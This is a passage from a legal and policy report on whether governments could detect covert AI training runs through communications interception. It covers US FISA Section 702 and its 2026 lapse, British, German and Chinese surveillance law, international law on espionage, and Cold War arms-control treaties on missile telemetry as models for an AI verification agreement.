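The 2024 law also widened the range of companies the government can compel to help. Two years earlier, the surveillance court had sided with an unidentified company that refused to take part. The details are secret, but sources told reporters that the case concerned a data centre service, according to NCJA's *Privacy advocates dispute data center provision in wiretap bill*, a digest of press coverage. The judges reportedly found that the law did not cover the service because it did not itself let users send or receive messages. Congress responded by covering any service provider with access to equipment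 that "is being or may be used to transmit or store" communications. It exempted homes, community facilities, restaurants, and public accommodation such as hotels.

The landlord of a shared data centre never handles the tenants' data, but its technicians have physical access to the machines. ZwillGen, an American law firm, read the court's rulings as excluding companies that merely had access to equipment. Under the new wording, the NSA could probably order the landlord to help copy a foreign tenant's traffic.

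The Senate Intelligence Committee disputes such a broad reading. It says in the Congressional Record's *Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act Explanatory Statement* (2024) that Congress intends the change to cover only the type of company in the court case, and that the number of such companies is "extremely small". The Justice Department promised to report every six months on how it uses the change. But the law's wording is much broader than the committee's description. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that opposes the change, says the government deliberately chose broad language to conceal the type of provider in the case. Goitein (2026), who works there, told Congress that the law reaches "a dizzying range" of companies and organisations.

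Even on the widest reading of the law, the target must be a foreigner abroad, so the NSA would have to target the foreign customer, not the data centre. It is also unclear whether the data from a training run counts as a communication. An email about the run clearly does, but gradients pass between machines in the same building, and no published ruling appears to settle how the law treats them.

### The lapse of Section 702

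Congress had set Section 702 to expire on 20 April 2026, but it passed short extensions while it debated a longer one. The House voted 235 to 191 to renew the law until 2029, but a Senate motion to take up the bill failed 47 to 52, according to Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?* Negotiations broke down after President Trump chose Bill Pulte, who had no demonstrated national security experience, as acting director of national intelligence, according to *FISA* (Grayer, Kim and DeChalus, 2026). Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

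Collection under Section 702 did not stop when the law lapsed. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that existing orders remain valid until they expire, and that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court reportedly issued its latest one-year approval in March 2026. The Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027. Grayer and colleagues report that carriers warned they could not be expected to bear the legal liability after the lapse. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the protection from liability also continues, and the court can still hold a company in contempt if it disobeys.

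In November Jay Clayton, by then the director of national intelligence, told Congress that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of communications collected. He still wanted a quick renewal, in case companies began to refuse to cooperate. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, urged Republicans to act before Democrats take control of both chambers in January, according to Mother Jones' *Top intelligence Democrat says GOP should renew spy program* (2026). There was no sign of a renewal by early December.

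If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target under Title I of FISA once the current approval expires. They would have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. They should be able to show this for a military laboratory. For a private developer, they would usually have to show that a foreign government was behind it, which may be what they need the interception to find out. Title I lets the president authorise interception without a court order for signals other than speech that come from property a foreign power openly and exclusively controls. A server room in an embassy might qualify, but rented racks in a commercial data centre would not.

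The lapse doesn't affect what the NSA collects abroad under Executive Order 12333. In June two senior Republican senators urged the administration to identify the targets it might lose and, if necessary, to draft a new executive order to fill the gap.

### An American company at home

FISA treats nearly all companies incorporated in the United States as "US persons," including most American subsidiaries of foreign companies. To target such a company, the government needs an individual court order based on probable cause that the company is a foreign power or works for one. Hiding a training run from competitors or California's regulators does not put a company in either category.

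Interception is no easier for the police. American courts authorise wiretaps to gather evidence of serious crimes, whereas a developer who breaks California's SB 53 faces a civil penalty. If Congress made secret training above some size a felony, a judge could approve wiretaps on particular suspects, but investigators still could not scan everyone's traffic to find out who was training. They would do better to demand a company's records and electricity bills or talk to its employees, none of which requires interception.

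American companies still appear in the NSA's data when they write to foreign targets. If the NSA was monitoring a chip broker in Malaysia, it would also collect an American laboratory's emails to the broker. The FBI can then search the data it receives from the NSA for the laboratory's name without a warrant, although the law restricts searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. By the FBI's count, its searches for Americans' data fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025. The dispute in Congress over renewing the law is largely about whether such searches should require a warrant.

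Some American companies also train models abroad, where the lapse has weakened their protection. As Liu (2023) explains in *Reauthorization of Title VII of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act*, the 2008 law made the protection of overseas targets depend mainly on nationality and had separate sections for Americans. Those sections, which required a court order, lapsed with Section 702. New operations now fall under an older rule in Executive Order 12333, under which the attorney general alone decides whether there is probable cause that an American target abroad is working for a foreign power.

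### Britain, Germany and China

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 is more open about bulk interception. A minister can issue a bulk warrant in the interests of national security, and a senior judge must approve it. The main aim must be to intercept communications that people outside the British Islands send or receive. Covert training by a hostile state would fit these terms, and the Act has no short list of dangers like the one in the American order. Economic well-being can also justify a warrant, but only if it is relevant to national security and the information concerns people abroad. Analysts generally need a further, targeted warrant to read the content of messages from someone in Britain.

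A 2024 amendment lets British agencies ask which internet users connected to a particular service during a particular period, even without a suspect. If a run like Covenant-72B were illegal, agencies could use this power to identify British participants who connected to the same storage address every 21 minutes. The amendment also relaxed the rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, such as collections of scientific papers. An agency could use these to look for researchers who had stopped publishing. Ministers can also require some communications companies to warn them before making changes, such as adding new encryption, that would reduce the government's access to data.

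The European Court of Human Rights set conditions for bulk interception in *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* in May 2021. The case concerned Britain's previous law and followed Snowden's disclosures. The court accepted that a state may intercept in bulk to protect its security, but it required safeguards from beginning to end:

1. A body independent of the government authorises the operation at the start.
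2. The agency considers at each stage whether the intrusion is necessary and proportionate.
3. Someone independent supervises the work and can review it afterwards.

The court ruled against Britain's old system because ministers approved the warrants, applications didn't have to describe the categories of search terms, and nobody had to approve in advance the terms that identified a particular person. The court also doubted that collecting metadata is necessarily less intrusive than collecting content. An agency therefore can't avoid the safeguards by promising to do only traffic analysis.

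These conditions would make it difficult for an agency to search for training by its traffic pattern. The agency would presumably have to describe the pattern in its application, for example large files passing between the same sites at regular intervals. It would then have to convince an independent body that scanning millions of people's traffic for this pattern was proportionate, even though no test on real data centres has been published and nearly every alarm might be false. An application to follow the suppliers of one suspicious site would have a much better chance of approval.

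In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* in 2023, the same court ruled that these protections also cover people living abroad when British agencies intercept their communications in Britain.

Germany's Constitutional Court had gone further in May 2020, when it held that the constitution protects the communications of foreigners abroad against German intelligence. It allowed surveillance without specific suspicion in principle, but required clear purposes, limits on volume and independent oversight. The law that followed caps collection at 30% of the capacity of all the world's telecommunications networks. The cap is so high that the rules on purpose and oversight matter much more.

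A second German ruling, from October 2024, is more relevant to AI. It concerned the interception of traffic between Germany and other countries to detect cyberattacks. The court agreed that cyberattacks were a serious enough danger to justify interception, but it found the safeguards inadequate and let the rules stand only until the end of 2026. German law lists the dangers for which the foreign intelligence service may intercept this traffic, and covert AI training isn't on the list. Parliament could add it, but would have to persuade the court that the danger was comparable.

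Chinese law restricts intelligence agencies less. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 lets them use the "necessary" means at home and abroad, and obliges organisations and citizens to support their work. The Cybersecurity Law requires network operators to give the security services technical assistance. Agencies need internal approval for intrusive techniques, but not approval from an independent court. China has also made it riskier for people to help foreign agencies collect intelligence. A revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data related to national security even if they are not state secrets. Under it, a repairman who forwarded a data centre's cooling plans to a foreigner might be committing espionage.

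### Espionage in international law

No treaty generally forbids states to spy on one another in peacetime. Nearly every state spies abroad while punishing foreign spies who work on its territory. Some lawyers think espionage is lawful because nothing prohibits it. Others think the usual rules apply to whatever the spy does, so an agent who secretly enters another country to plant a device breaches its sovereignty even if the eavesdropping itself breaks no rule.

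International courts have rarely had to rule on whether one state may intercept another's communications. In 2013 East Timor took Australia to the International Court of Justice after Australian agents seized documents from its lawyer. East Timor had accused Australia of bugging its cabinet office during negotiations over oil and gas. In March 2014 the court ordered Australia not to interfere with East Timor's communications with its legal advisers. The two countries later ended the case before the court gave a full ruling.

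Intercepting a cable on one's own territory raises few problems under these rules, though domestic courts may object. States disagree more about remote intrusion, such as breaking into a laboratory's computers to read a training log. Britain's attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that he saw no specific rule against cyber operations that violate sovereignty, beyond the ban on intervening in another state's affairs. Reading a log does not breach that ban, because intervention in this sense requires coercion.

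France took a stricter position in 2019, holding that any unauthorised penetration of French systems by another state may breach French sovereignty. In 2024 the African Union adopted a common position that any unauthorised access by a state to computer infrastructure on another state's territory is unlawful. Under that position, reading the log would be illegal even if the intruder changed nothing.

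The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, falls between the two. It isn't binding, but government lawyers often consult it. The experts thought that sovereignty is a rule that a cyber operation can breach, and that cyber espionage does not in itself break international law, although the method used might. Most considered remote copying of data lawful however serious the loss, while a few would make an exception for something like nuclear launch codes. Someone who took that minority view might also make an exception for the weights of a very dangerous model.

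By the same reasoning, an intruder who shut down the cluster would probably breach sovereignty, because the computers would stop working. According to most of the experts, an agent who entered the country and attached a device to a rack would too. The choice of reading also determines how the victim may respond. The victim can protest, expel diplomats or impose legal sanctions in either case, but can take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts in proportion to the wrong, only if the intrusion was unlawful.

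The law of the sea also limits listening for underwater data centres. Foreign ships have a right of "innocent passage" through a state's territorial waters, but passage stops being innocent if they collect information that harms the state's security. A ship that lowered a microphone there would lose its right of passage.

In September 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi also reached a political understanding that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets to give its companies a commercial advantage. Like the later American order, it restricts commercial spying but not spying for national security.

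### Treaties that kept missile signals readable

Arms control treaties have protected some forms of espionage. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to use their national technical means of verification in a way consistent with generally recognised principles of international law, and not to interfere with the other's means when they were used this way. They also agreed not to deliberately conceal things to impede verification, although they didn't have to change their existing construction practices.

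The treaty never defined national technical means. Everyone understood that they included satellites, and in practice they also included the stations, ships and aircraft that intercepted signals from missile tests. A foreign listener can use a missile's telemetry, such as readings of acceleration and fuel use, to estimate its weight and how many warheads it releases.

These readings became crucial to the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II) of 1979, which let each side develop only one new type of light intercontinental missile. A modified missile counted as new if its length, diameter or weight differed from the original's by more than 5%. Satellite photographs could help measure a missile's length but could not reveal a small change in its weight. The two sides therefore agreed that each could encrypt telemetry except when this impeded verification of the treaty.

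The exception was hard to apply, because only the listening side knew which readings it needed. In 1984 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of encrypting too much. Soviet officials reportedly asked which readings the Americans were missing, and the Americans refused to say, because the answer would have revealed what they could intercept. The United States never ratified the treaty, although for several years both sides said they would observe its limits.

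The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, replaced this judgement with a much simpler rule. Each side had to broadcast all the telemetry from its missile flight tests and, with a few exceptions, could not encrypt or jam it. After each test, it also had to hand over the recordings and the information needed to interpret them, so the other side no longer had to reveal what it had intercepted.

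START I expired in 2009, and its successor, New START, required much less. The two sides exchanged telemetry on an equal number of launches, up to five a year, and the side that launched the missiles chose which ones. The treaty had no general ban on encryption. It relied on inspectors to check the number of warheads on individual missiles, so telemetry was no longer essential. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, and New START expired on 5 February 2026.

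The United States and the Soviet Union both had reasons to leave their missile telemetry readable. Each wanted to monitor the other's missiles and could not expect to do so if it hid its own signals. Telemetry also let the Americans check important limits from outside the Soviet Union, which refused to admit inspectors for much of the Cold War. Both could tolerate this disclosure because the readings showed how a missile performed without explaining how to build it. Missiles had to send this information by radio anyway, so the treaties could restrict concealment without having to create a new signal.

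### What an AI agreement would have to say

An AI agreement could copy the promise not to interfere with national technical means, but it would have to define them. If it protected only methods consistent with international law, satellites and taps on a state's own cables would probably qualify. Break-ins would remain in dispute because Britain and France interpret that law differently. A government that wanted its agencies to read training logs remotely would need the text to permit it explicitly, and few other governments would agree to that.

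The ban on deliberate concealment would be harder to copy. The 1972 treaty exempted current construction practices, and an AI agreement with a similar exemption for current commercial practices would allow nearly all the encryption that now frustrates interceptors. Without an exemption, the ban could outlaw ordinary security at a bank or hospital. The agreement would need to name the particular practices it bans, such as keeping a link between two AI sites artificially full so that nobody can see when they exchange data.

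A direct equivalent of START I would require developers to send their gradients unencrypted, which no developer could accept. Someone who had the starting model and recorded every update could add them up to obtain the finished model, whereas a missile's telemetry isn't enough to reproduce the missile. An AI agreement would have to cover information that reveals less, such as the volume and timing of traffic between registered sites. This wouldn't give the total FLOP, so developers would also have to supply measurements from inside the data centre. The gateway designed by Cankaya and colleagues is closer to START I's exchange of recordings, because it gives inspectors a record they can check later without making the content public.

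A ban on concealment would change what an accuser has to prove, though it would not make a hidden site send readable signals. If a state disguised a large data centre as a warehouse, the disguise could itself be a violation, whether or not anyone could show that the chips inside were training a model.
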